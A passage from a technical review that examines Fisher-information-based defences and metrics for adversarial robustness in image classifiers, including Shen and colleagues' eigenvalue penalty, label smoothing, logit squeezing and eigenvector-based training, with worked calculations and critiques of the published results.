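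*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also adapted VAT's penalty to adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10, but found only minor gains over a baseline without unlabelled data. A simpler method worked much better. It labels the extra images with an ordinary classifier and then trains robustly on them.

All three comparisons predate AutoAttack, so the non-zero scores are probably somewhat too high. The two whose attacks are described above used $\ell_\infty$ budgets and a signed gradient rather than the eigenvector. They are evidence that a single step is a poor replacement for a multi-step attack, but they do not measure how much $\ell_2$ robustness a network gains from training against the top eigenvector of $F(x)$.

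## What does the 2019 largest-eigenvalue defence penalise, and did it work?

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information*, set out to penalise $\lambda_{\max}$, but the term they finally added to the loss contains no input gradients. For class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and a weight $\mu$, it is

$$\mu \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

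This needs no extra pass through the network, so it takes less computation than the penalties described so far. But it depends only on how confident the prediction is, not on how fast the prediction changes with the input.

### From the eigenvalue to a sum of reciprocals

The defence began as an answer to the one-step spectral attack of Zhao and colleagues, which perturbs an image along the top eigenvector of $F(x)$. If a large eigenvalue makes that attack possible, a smaller one should prevent it, so Shen and colleagues started from the loss

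$$L(\theta) + \mu\, \lambda_{\max}(F(x))$$

They saw two obstacles. The matrix is too large, and its largest eigenvalue has no explicit formula.

To deal with the size of $F(x)$, Shen and colleagues used the exact factorisation $F(x) = J_p^\top G_s J_p$ from earlier, where $J_p$ is the probability Jacobian. $G_s = \mathrm{diag}(1/p)$ is the $K \times K$ Fisher matrix of the softmax output, with the probabilities as the variables. But they then put $\lambda_{\max}(G_s)$ into the loss instead of $\lambda_{\max}(F(x))$, so the penalty leaves out the Jacobian.

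To get an explicit formula, the paper replaces $\lambda_{\max}(G_s)$ with an upper bound, the trace of $G_s$, which equals $\sum_i 1/p_i$. This was unnecessary because $G_s$ is diagonal, so its largest eigenvalue is its largest entry, $1/\min_i p_i$. The replacement matters little, though, since the trace is at most $K$ times the largest eigenvalue.

Losing the Jacobian matters much more. The trace of the full matrix is

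$$\mathrm{tr}\, F(x) = \sum_i \frac{\|\nabla_x p_i\|_2^2}{p_i}$$

and the 2019 penalty is what remains if every gradient in this formula has length 1. There is a valid inequality between the two eigenvalues, $\lambda_{\max}(F(x)) \le \|J_p\|^2\, \lambda_{\max}(G_s)$, where $\|J_p\|$ is the largest factor by which $J_p$ can stretch a vector. A small $G_s$ therefore guarantees a small $F(x)$ only if something also limits $J_p$, and nothing in the loss does. The matrix $P$ from the exact method is just as small as $G_s$ and keeps the gradients, but it takes $K$ backward passes to compute.

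### Confidence and sensitivity move in opposite directions

With two classes the missing factor is easy to see. *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations* (2022) derives the output Fisher information for this case, $1/(p(1-p))$, and obtains the input matrix by multiplying it on both sides by the derivative of $p$ with respect to the input. In the two-class linear model that derivative is $p(1-p)\,w$, so

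$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} \cdot \left( p(1-p) \right)^2 \|w\|_2^2 = p(1-p)\, \|w\|_2^2$$

The 2019 penalty keeps only the first factor, since $1/p + 1/(1-p) = 1/(p(1-p))$. The product of the penalty and $\lambda_{\max}$ is always $\|w\|_2^2$, so for fixed weights one goes up whenever the other goes down. With $\|w\|_2 = 10$:

| Lead in logits | Probability | $\sum_i 1/p_i$ | $\lambda_{\max}$ |
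|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 4.0 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 5.1 | 19.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.924 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 0.665 |

Shen and colleagues argued that overconfident predictions are especially vulnerable, because a probability close to zero makes the sum of reciprocals very large. A given change in a tiny probability does change the KL divergence a lot, but the softmax function also makes such a change harder to produce, and this second effect is squared.

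The fixed-weight comparison leaves out the fact that training can also change the weights. For the input with a lead of 5 and a decision boundary at a distance of 0.5, the combined loss $-\log p + \mu/(p(1-p))$ with $\mu = 0.02$ is smallest at $p \approx 0.87$. Training can reach this value by multiplying all the logits by 0.38. This lowers the sum of reciprocals from 150 to 8.8 but raises $\lambda_{\max}$, which the defence was designed to suppress, from 0.665 to 1.63. The boundary stays where it was, so the classifier is no harder to fool at this input.

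The term does penalise saturation, which a penalty on the real $\lambda_{\max}$ can encourage, so the two might work better together than either does alone.

### The prediction that minimises the loss

$\sum_i 1/p_i$ is smallest when every class has the same probability, so penalising it could reduce accuracy. Shen and colleagues argued that the ordinary loss keeps the predicted probabilities from becoming equal, and that accuracy depends only on the order of the probabilities, not the size of the largest one.

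The optimum shows how low the confidence can go. Suppose there are ten classes and the correct one has probability $p$. By symmetry the other nine share the rest equally, with $(1-p)/9$ each, so the loss for one image is

$$-\log p + \mu \left( \frac{1}{p} + \frac{81}{1-p} \right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{\mu}{p^2} = \frac{81\mu}{(1-p)^2}$$

For $\mu = 0.02$, one of the values in the experiments, the solution is $p \approx 0.31$, which leaves about 0.077 for each other class. The correct class is still ahead, though by only 1.4 logits. The reply about accuracy is therefore sound, but it doesn't address robustness.

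The factor of 81 is $(K-1)^2$, so the same $\mu$ has a much stronger effect with more classes. For the 43 classes of the traffic-sign dataset that Shen and colleagues also used, the optimum at $\mu = 0.02$ would be a probability of 3.9% for the correct class and 2.3% for each of the others.

This is close to an older technique called label smoothing, which softens the training labels. With $K$ classes, the target is $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ for the correct class instead of 1, and $\alpha/K$ for every other class instead of 0. Cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction equals the target, so with ten classes and $\alpha = 0.77$ the best prediction is 0.31 for the correct class and 0.077 for each of the others, the same as the optimum of the Fisher-derived loss.

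Shen and colleagues argued that their method was better founded than label smoothing because smoothing assumes without justification that the wrong classes are equally likely, while their own term is derived mathematically. But their term, the sum of reciprocals, also treats the wrong classes alike, and its optimum spreads the remaining probability evenly over them. The derivation also fails at the step that drops the Jacobian.

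Label smoothing penalises very confident predictions far less than the sum of reciprocals does. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) proves that label smoothing is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the gap between the correct class's logit and the others. That penalty grows linearly with the gap, while the sum of reciprocals grows exponentially.

### What the experiments measured

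Shen and colleagues trained three networks: a small convolutional network on MNIST, a simplified 11-layer VGG on CIFAR-10 and a 14-layer ResNet on German traffic signs. Without the penalty, the networks' accuracies were about 99%, 90.5% and 98.5%. They mainly measured the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes the network to misclassify.

The main result is that on MNIST, under the one-step spectral attack, the fooling ratio was below 10% at $\mu = 0.022$ and a perturbation size of 6, while clean accuracy was 98.8%. If size means Euclidean length, 6 is very large, equivalent to changing every pixel by 55 of the 255 grey levels. The fooling ratio under the same attack also fell on the other two datasets.

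On MNIST with $\mu = 0.02$, three other one-step attacks that follow the gradient of the loss did much better, with fooling ratios above 60% at size 6. Shen and colleagues wrote of this case that "our scheme fails". They thought it reasonable that their method worked better against the spectral attack, which had inspired it, and pointed out that the other attacks' fooling ratios were low for small perturbations.

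The 2019 paper also tested a network trained with $\mu = 0.024$ against nine attacks from a public toolbox that look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. For all nine, the average perturbation was larger than on the undefended network, by factors from 1.24 to 1.73. An attack that alters as few pixels as possible had to change 48 instead of 28, and PGD needed an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.110 instead of 0.073. This is the best evidence for the defence, since the undefended network faced the same attacks.

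Some of these gains are probably smaller than they look. The reported $\ell_2$ distances, which lie between 0.001 and 0.008, cannot be Euclidean lengths. A perturbation of length 0.002 changes no pixel by more than 0.002, but the $\ell_\infty$ attacks on the same networks needed changes of at least 0.07. The distances make sense as mean squared changes per pixel. If so, the values of 0.00145 and 0.00204 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation by optimisation, correspond to lengths of about 1.07 and 1.26, an increase of 19% rather than 41%.

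On this reading, the toolbox results also undermine the headline result, because the low fooling ratio mostly reflects how weak the spectral attack is against this network. An average of 0.00204 over 784 pixels gives an average squared length of 1.6, so at most $1.6/36$, or 4.4%, of the images can need a perturbation of length 6 or more. If the Carlini-Wagner attack found an example for every image, it would therefore fool at least 95% of them at size 6, where the spectral attack fooled fewer than 10%. The paper defines the size as a squared length when it introduces the spectral attack and as a length in the experiments. If 6 is the squared length, the figure is still at least 73%.

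Tests with transferred examples add little evidence that the defence works. The defended network correctly classified 96% to 99% of the toolbox examples made for the original network, but the original network also correctly classified 89% to 97% of those made for the defended network for seven of the nine attacks. Shen and colleagues explained that the toolbox stops at the smallest perturbation that fools its target, and that perturbation may not fool a different network. They called the result "reasonably acceptable" and suggested combining the method with other defences.

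The paper does not compare the defence with adversarial training or test it against an attack adapted to the new loss. The closest evidence comes from other penalties that lower confidence, which researchers have attacked much more thoroughly.

### The case for lowering confidence

Goibert and Dohmatob tested label smoothing and three variants that give the probability taken from the correct class to different wrong classes. One variant gives all of it to the least likely class, and another gives it to the most likely wrong class. Training with these methods took no longer than usual, whereas adversarial training with three PGD steps took at least three times as long, and in some cases 15 times as long.

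On MNIST, a network trained with ordinary label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.005$ kept 81.7% accuracy under an iterated gradient attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, compared with 11.4% for an undefended network and 94.0% for an adversarially trained one. At a budget of 0.4, the label-smoothed network kept 81.5%, while the adversarially trained one dropped to 49.8%.

The attack in that last comparison probably got stuck, so the result is weak evidence for label smoothing. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can turn black pixels into 40% grey and white ones into 60% grey, which removes most of the contrast from a digit, yet doubling the budget from 0.2 to 0.4 barely helped. Goibert and Dohmatob mention in a footnote that they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for too few iterations on two of their larger setups, and that more iterations would have broken the models.

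Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, give a clearer account of when lower confidence should help. If the logits are roughly linear near an image, the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that changes class $y$ to class $k$ has size

$$\epsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1}$$

The numerator is the logit gap and the denominator measures how fast an attacker can close it, so this ratio is also unaffected by rescaling the logits. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces the logit gap, but the denominator much more. They then asked whether shrinking the logits directly would also shrink the gradients.

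Besides label smoothing, they used logit squeezing, which adds a multiple $\beta$ of the size of the logits to the loss. They tried both with and without Gaussian noise on the training images. These are their MNIST results under a 40-step PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
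| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.75$, no noise | 99.37% | 0.00% |
| Noise only, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 99.23% | 11.75% |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.75$, with noise | 99.23% | 78.35% |
| Logit squeezing, $\beta = 2$, with noise | 99.21% | 79.13% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% |

The first row is the most relevant to the 2019 defence. At $\alpha = 0.75$ the targets are 0.325 and 0.075, almost exactly the optimum for $\mu = 0.02$. The network has no robustness at this budget. The distances Shen and colleagues measured are consistent with that. If PGD needs an average change of 0.110, at most 37% of images can need a change of 0.3 or more.

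Noise probably helps because it brings the input gradients back into the training objective. A network that has to predict 0.325 for an image and for many noisy copies of it cannot change its prediction quickly between them. Lowering confidence only at the training images does not limit how quickly the prediction changes around them. In the linear approximation, Shafahi and colleagues found that label smoothing without noise slightly reduced robustness, because the logit gap shrank as much as the gradients did.

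On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing with noise seemed to beat adversarial training. One network trained this way had 92.68% clean accuracy and 52.55% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Training it also took about a quarter of the computation, by a count of forward and backward passes.

But the lead shrank under longer attacks. A similar network scored 52.30% against a 20-step attack, 49.86% when nine random restarts were added, and 40.94% against 1,000 steps. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that this network was less robust than the adversarially trained one against such strong attacks. They still judged the loss surface smooth, based on plots around eight images, and argued that the gradients were not misleading.

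### What stronger attacks found

Logit squeezing came from 2018 work by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow on adversarial logit pairing, a defence that trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they also paired unperturbed images with each other to see how much the pairing itself contributed. This clean logit pairing appeared to improve robustness, even though the paired images often belonged to different classes. That suggested that small logits were enough to improve robustness, and logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits directly.

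Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, retrained these defences and attacked them harder. On MNIST, the basic attack was PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 from one random start. The strong attack used 200 steps of about 0.2 from each of 10,000 starts, and they counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed. On CIFAR-10, they increased the steps from 10 to 400 and the starts from one to 100, allowing perturbations of up to 16/255.

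Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) did the same for label smoothing in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, with $\alpha = 0.9$ on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their basic attack was 20-step PGD, and their strongest used 20 restarts from points chosen to produce varied logits. The first six rows below come from Mosbach and colleagues and the last two from Fu and colleagues.

| Training | Dataset and budget | Basic PGD | Strongest attack |
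|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing with noise | MNIST, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing with noise | MNIST, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | MNIST, 0.3 | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| Clean logit pairing with noise | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing with noise | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Label smoothing | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74.83% | 0.15% |
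| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.24% | 49.13% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing and label smoothing both look better than adversarial training under the basic attack, but neither retains more than 2% accuracy under the strongest one. The MNIST result for logit squeezing also bears on the claim that noise makes these penalties work. Mosbach and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise of the same size as Shafahi and colleagues, $\sigma = 0.5$, and got a similar score under basic PGD. Nearly all of the robustness they measured was due to the weakness of that attack. The CIFAR-10 networks of Shafahi and colleagues kept 40.94% accuracy against a 1,000-step attack, but they were not tested against the strongest attack's combination of step sizes and restarts.

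Label smoothing showed the usual signs of gradient masking. Fu and colleagues' smoothed network had lower accuracy under a one-step attack (67.17%) than under a 20-step attack (74.83%). They also tested it on PGD examples generated on an ordinarily trained network, without using the smoothed network's gradients. It classified only 8.15% of these correctly, while two adversarially trained networks classified 85.15% and 88.63% correctly. The attack that generated these examples could use the whole perturbation budget, whereas Shen and colleagues' transfer tests used minimal perturbations.

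The penalty prevents saturation, so saturation cannot be the cause here. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the logits of an ordinary network ranged from about $-5$ to 15, and those of the smoothed network from $-0.08$ to 0.7. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many local maxima, where an attack from one starting point can stop without reaching an adversarial example. That explains why larger steps and more restarts work so well. It is less clear why lowering confidence distorts the loss this way, and Fu and colleagues wrote that they had not found the reason.

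The version of logit pairing that uses adversarial examples had a mixed record. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that its pairing term works partly by limiting the logits, which would make it another confidence penalty. Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, with perturbations of up to 16/255. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced this to 0.6% on the publicly released model by running PGD for up to 1,000 steps. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figure came from other, unreleased models. In smaller experiments, Mosbach and colleagues found that adversarial logit pairing kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack, slightly more than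 adversarial training. But it runs an attack at every training step, so it doesn't save the computation that a Fisher penalty is meant to save.

Confidence penalties can give misleading results even when they are only one part of a defence. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) combines single-step adversarial training with a larger random start and label smoothing, and shows that the smoothing masks gradients and makes the network look more robust than it is.

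The evidence from text is more favourable. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, found that label smoothing made language models such as BERT considerably more robust to several popular attacks and reduced confident mistakes on adversarial examples. But an attacker cannot change a sentence by a small continuous amount, so this result provides little evidence about perturbations within an $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ budget.

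### No direct re-test

Nobody appears to have tested the sum of reciprocals with AutoAttack or with an attack designed for it. It could differ from label smoothing in practice, since it penalises confident predictions more heavily. But it has almost the same optimum, and in Shen and colleagues' own measurements, a weak attack fails at a perturbation size where stronger ones succeed. In a proper test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy would most likely be close to zero.

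Later work on the input Fisher matrix has kept the Jacobian, including *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, which cites the 2019 defence, and the training method of Wei and colleagues. Shen and colleagues never trained a network on $\lambda_{\max}(F(x))$ and did not report its value before or after retraining. Their experiments are therefore evidence about a confidence penalty and do not test the original idea of suppressing the largest eigenvalue.

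## Does a smaller largest eigenvalue mean a model that is harder to fool?

Within a single network, images with a smaller $\lambda_{\max}$ are usually harder to attack, because they tend to lie further from the decision boundary. Published comparisons between networks are much less convincing, because $\lambda_{\max}$ depends on a network's confidence as well as on how near its boundaries are. The evidence is also indirect, coming mostly from attacks along the top eigenvector and from measurements on networks that learned to resist attacks by some means other than a penalty on $\lambda_{\max}$. Shen and colleagues tried to suppress $\lambda_{\max}$ during training, but the term they added to the loss penalises confidence instead, and they did not report whether the eigenvalue fell.

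### The top eigenvector as an attack

If the top eigenvector is the most damaging direction, an attack along it should succeed with smaller perturbations than other one-step attacks need. Zhao and colleagues compared their one-step spectral attack with a single step along the loss gradient. They tested both attacks on a small convolutional network (LeNet-5) on MNIST, a shortened VGG on CIFAR-10 and a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They used binary search to find the smallest perturbation that changed each prediction.

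| Dataset | Mean $\ell_2$ length, gradient | Mean $\ell_2$ length, eigenvector | Fooled, gradient | Fooled, eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.80 | 94.98% | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.21% | 97.85% |
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

The eigenvector's perturbations are shorter than the gradient's by 15% on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues concluded that eigenvectors describe a model's robustness better than gradients do, but the two directions are often almost the same. When the correct class $y$ and one rival $k$ hold nearly all the probability, the loss gradient and the top eigenvector both lie along $\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k$, as they always do when there are only two classes. The attacks can differ only when a third class has non-negligible probability, and even then the gradient is by definition the direction that raises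 the loss fastest for a very small step.

The eigenvector also takes longer to compute than the gradient attack, which needs one backward pass. Finding it by power iteration took 0.28 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 48 seconds on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues cut the ImageNet time to about 3 seconds by sampling classes from the model's prediction instead of summing over all 1,000.

### Large eigenvalues mark images near the boundary

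The same paper contains the most direct test of the eigenvalue. Zhao and colleagues took 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and plotted the length of the shortest perturbation that fooled the network against the logarithm of $\lambda_{\max}$. The length fell roughly linearly as the logarithm rose. They call the relationship obvious but give no correlation coefficient.

A straight line is what one would expect if the images differ mainly in how far the predicted class leads. Let $g$ be the lead over the closest rival and $s = \|\nabla g\|_2$ its slope. For a confident prediction, $\lambda_{\max} \approx e^{-g} s^2$, and the boundary is at a distance of about $r = g/s$. Eliminating $g$ gives

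$$r \approx \frac{2\log s - \log \lambda_{\max}}{s}$$

If $s$ is similar for all images, $r$ is a linear function of $\log \lambda_{\max}$. With $s = 10$, every tenfold increase in the eigenvalue brings the boundary 0.23 closer.

This also makes the result less impressive. If the slope hardly varies, the lead contains all the information, and it takes only one forward pass to compute. Zhao and colleagues did not plot the perturbation length against the lead, so it isn't clear that the eigenvalue adds anything. The ratio $g/s$ would be another natural comparison, since it estimates the distance directly and needs only one backward pass once the rival class is known.

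The line also depends on $s$, which differs from network to network, so the same eigenvalue can occur for a vulnerable image in one network and a safe image in another.

### Eigenvalues as a detector

Zhao and colleagues also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to separate attacked images from clean and noisy ones using the 20 largest eigenvalues of $F(x)$. With ten classes, at most nine eigenvalues can be non-zero, so at least 11 of the 20 inputs were only rounding error.

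The detector still worked well. Across five attacks, its area under the curve was between 0.93 and 0.99 on MNIST and between 0.80 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. In nine of these ten cases, it beat a detector that combined two earlier kinds of feature. On MNIST, a detector trained on one attack also detected the others, with areas of 0.89 or more.

These attacks probably stop close to the decision boundary, where $\lambda_{\max}$ peaks. In the two-class linear model, moving an image to the same distance on the other side of the boundary makes the prediction confidently wrong but leaves the eigenvalue unchanged. An attacker who knows about the detector could therefore look for a misclassified image with an ordinary eigenvalue.

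*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, stresses that a defence needs testing against attacks designed specifically to defeat it. Zhao and colleagues mention that Carlini and Wagner had bypassed earlier detectors by modifying the attack's objective, but did not try such an attack on their own detector. Their results show that the standard attacks of the time leave a trace in the eigenvalues, but an attack designed to avoid leaving one might succeed.

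### Fisher information during training

In *Understanding Adversarial Behavior of DNNs by Disentangling Non-Robust and Robust Components*, Shi, Liao and colleagues (2019) tracked the input Fisher matrix as networks learned CIFAR-10. They considered that $\lambda_{\max}$ required too much computation, so they measured the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The matrix has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so this norm lies between $\lambda_{\max}$ and $3\lambda_{\max}$, which makes it a reasonable substitute when the differences are large.

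In ordinary training of a 13-layer VGG and a 20-layer ResNet, the average norm on test images rose sharply along with accuracy. It also rose under PGD training and TRADES, but stayed much lower. Overconfidence is unlikely to explain the lower norm, because Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces the logit gap, and a smaller gap makes $F(x)$ larger if the gradients stay the same. The gradients probably shrank enough to outweigh this effect.

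This is good evidence that adversarial training lowers Fisher information. Testing whether lowering Fisher information by some other means makes a network robust requires a different experiment.

Shi and colleagues also have a theory for why ordinary training raises the norm. They take two images from different classes, expand the KL divergence between their predictions around the first image, and call the quadratic term the "non-robust component" and the rest the robust one. On this view, ordinary networks tell classes apart mainly through the quadratic term, and this makes them vulnerable.

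But two different images are usually too far apart for this split to be meaningful. In the two-class linear model, if two images are 1.0 apart and have leads of 5 and $-5$, the divergence between their predictions is 4.93 and the quadratic term is 0.33. Under this split, 93% of the separation is robust, even though each image is only 0.5 from the boundary. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms also affect robustness when the perturbation is not very small.

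*Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* reports a similar fall, but in the parameter Fisher matrix, which shrinks as the training budget $\epsilon$ grows for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The paper's theory concerns a different matrix, the Fisher information of a network's internal representation with respect to the input. The paper connects the two with a formula that multiplies the parameter matrix by Jacobians on both sides, so a smaller parameter matrix guarantees a smaller input-side matrix only if the Jacobians do not grow. The experiment does not measure the Jacobians, so it is not evidence about $\lambda_{\max}$ of $F(x)$.

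### The eigenvalue as a score for comparing models

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* proposes the average of $\lambda_{\max}$ over test images as a robustness score that requires no attack. Its simplest test compares a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 before and after adversarial training with the Carlini-Wagner attack. The average fell 66%, from 2.38 to 0.82, and the attack's success rate fell by a similar proportion, from 94% to 30%. But the success rate of 20-step PGD fell only from about 99% to 87%, so the network still lost most of its correct predictions to PGD despite its much smaller average eigenvalue.

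The paper then compares architectures and datasets. The last two columns of this table give the share of correctly classified images that each attack changed.

| Dataset | Network | Average $\lambda_{\max}$ | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
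| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.09 | 14.29% | 55.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.73 | 62.07% | 94.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 0.55 | 65.22% | 93.48% |
| COVID-19 radiographs | ResNet-18 | 5.95 | 37.08% | 98.88% |
| COVID-19 radiographs | ViT-B/16 | 2.11 | 20.25% | 98.73% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1.11 | 95.24% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 has a lower $\lambda_{\max}$ than the ResNet, but both the Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks fool it more often. Across the four CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between $\lambda_{\max}$ and the attack success rate is 0.8 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.4 for PGD. A random ordering of four networks would give a correlation of 0.8 or higher one time in six.

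The largest eigenvalue is a worse guide to robustness in comparisons between datasets. The ResNet's is five times as large on the radiographs as on ImageNet, yet the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeds less than half as often on the radiographs. The paper lists this dependence on the data as a limitation.

The success rates also seem to come from very few images. The ResNet's CIFAR-10 rates exactly match 17 and 66 out of 74, and the ViT's fit 26 and 64 out of 66. Every row of the table fits a denominator below 100, which suggests about 100 test images per network, although the paper describes samples of 500. With so few images, the 16-point gap between the ViT and the ResNet under Carlini-Wagner has a standard error of about 8 points. Both the reversal and the agreement in the rest of the ranking are therefore weak evidence about the score.

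PGD fools nearly everything, so it hardly separates the networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for only 20 steps with one fixed setting, and its low success rates are probably due more to those limits than to robustness.

### Agreement with other gradient-based scores

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* also reports that $\lambda_{\max}$ ranks the four CIFAR-10 networks in the same order as two older scores. One is a local Lipschitz constant, which the paper approximates by the size of the logit gradients at the image. The other is CLEVER, which uses the largest gradient among points sampled around the image to estimate how fast the lead can shrink. Across individual CIFAR-10 images, the Fisher and Lipschitz scores have a correlation of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the network.

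This agreement is weak evidence about attacks, because all three scores come from the same gradients. If the gradients are misleading, all three scores will be wrong. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) demonstrates this problem for CLEVER. One example is a staircase function, which is flat between its steps and so has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The Fisher matrix is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, even if the next step is very close. CLEVER at least samples points around the image, whereas $\lambda_{\max}$ uses only the image itself.

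The paper's other score, the average of $1/\lambda_{\max}$, matches the Carlini-Wagner ranking of the four networks exactly. But a few very confident predictions can dominate this average, which makes it too unstable to be a good basis for choosing a model. In the linear model with $\|w\|_2 = 10$, an image with a lead of 20 has a $1/\lambda_{\max}$ of about 4.9 million, which would alone add almost 10,000 to the average in a sample of 500. The paper's value for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 is 97,686 in one table and 1.04 in another, possibly because the training differed.

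The paper also derives a theoretical ranking from upper bounds on each architecture's Jacobian. From least to most robust, the order is DenseNet, VGG, ResNet and ViT. In the experiment, however, VGG was the hardest to fool by a wide margin.

The general bound behind this ranking contains an error in the main text, which states that

$$\lambda_{\max} \le \max_k p_k(1-p_k)\, \|J\|_2^2$$

where $J$ is the logit Jacobian and $\|J\|_2$ its largest singular value. Take a single input $x$ and two logits, $x$ and $-x$. At $x = 0$ both probabilities are 0.5 and $\|J\|_2^2 = 2$, so the stated bound is 0.5. The true value of $\lambda_{\max}$ is 1. The reason is that the top eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ is 0.5 here, twice the largest $p_k(1-p_k)$. The paper's appendix includes the missing factor of 2, and the measurements do not use the bound, so they are unaffected.

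The score also doesn't save time compared with running the attacks. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, it took over three times as long as PGD and 2.8 times as long as the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### Training on the signed eigenvector

Where Shen and colleagues tried to suppress the eigenvalue with a penalty, Wei and colleagues use the top eigenvector to generate training images. Their method, structured confidence perturbation, finds the top eigenvector $v$ through the small $K \times K$ matrix and makes one perturbed copy of each image:

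$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(v), \qquad \epsilon = 8/255$$

The network then trains on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss with no penalty on $\lambda_{\max}$. This is adversarial training with an unusual one-step attack.

Some details of the attack are odd. Taking the sign of $v$ turns an $\ell_2$ solution into an $\ell_\infty$ step, but not necessarily the worst one. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Wei and colleagues do not check whether $v$ or $-v$ raises the loss, so some of the perturbed images may be easier to classify than the originals. The tests use AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, although a full signed step of 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74.

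The results nevertheless look strong. The table gives the median $\lambda_{\max}$ and the accuracy under two attacks for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The hybrid attack, the paper's other method, takes several gradient steps on the sum of the cross-entropy and the KL divergence. MI-FGSM and PI-FGSM are variants of the iterated gradient attack.

| Attack used in training | Median $\lambda_{\max}$ | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 10-step Carlini-Wagner |
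|---|---|---|---|
| Signed eigenvector | 0.029 | 70.47% | 55.25% |
| Hybrid | 0.113 | 70.15% | 60.33% |
| PI-FGSM | 0.133 | 64.22% | 48.37% |
| PGD | 0.144 | 62.37% | 46.20% |
| MI-FGSM | 0.226 | 64.11% | 50.98% |
| TRADES | 0.301 | 64.93% | 48.74% |

The network with the smallest eigenvalue has the highest AutoAttack score, and Wei and colleagues take the low eigenvalues as support for their geometric explanation. The rest of the table does not fit that explanation. TRADES has twice the median eigenvalue of PGD training, yet it is more robust under both AutoAttack and Carlini-Wagner. Among the four established methods, a higher median goes with slightly better robustness, with rank correlations of 0.4 and 0.6 under the two attacks respectively.

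The size of the drop in the median doesn't match the size of the change in accuracy either. Going from the hybrid attack to the eigenvector divides the median by four, but raises accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points under AutoAttack and lowers it by five under Carlini-Wagner. Going from PI-FGSM to the hybrid attack lowers the median by only 15%, yet raises AutoAttack accuracy by six points. Since the hybrid attack does about as well without computing an eigenvector, the gain over PGD training probably comes from something the two new methods share.

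The baselines also need a closer look, because Wei and colleagues trained with $\ell_\infty$ steps and tested in $\ell_2$. Networks trained for $\ell_2$ from the start are a fairer comparison. Croce and Hein tested two of similar size with AutoAttack at the same budget:

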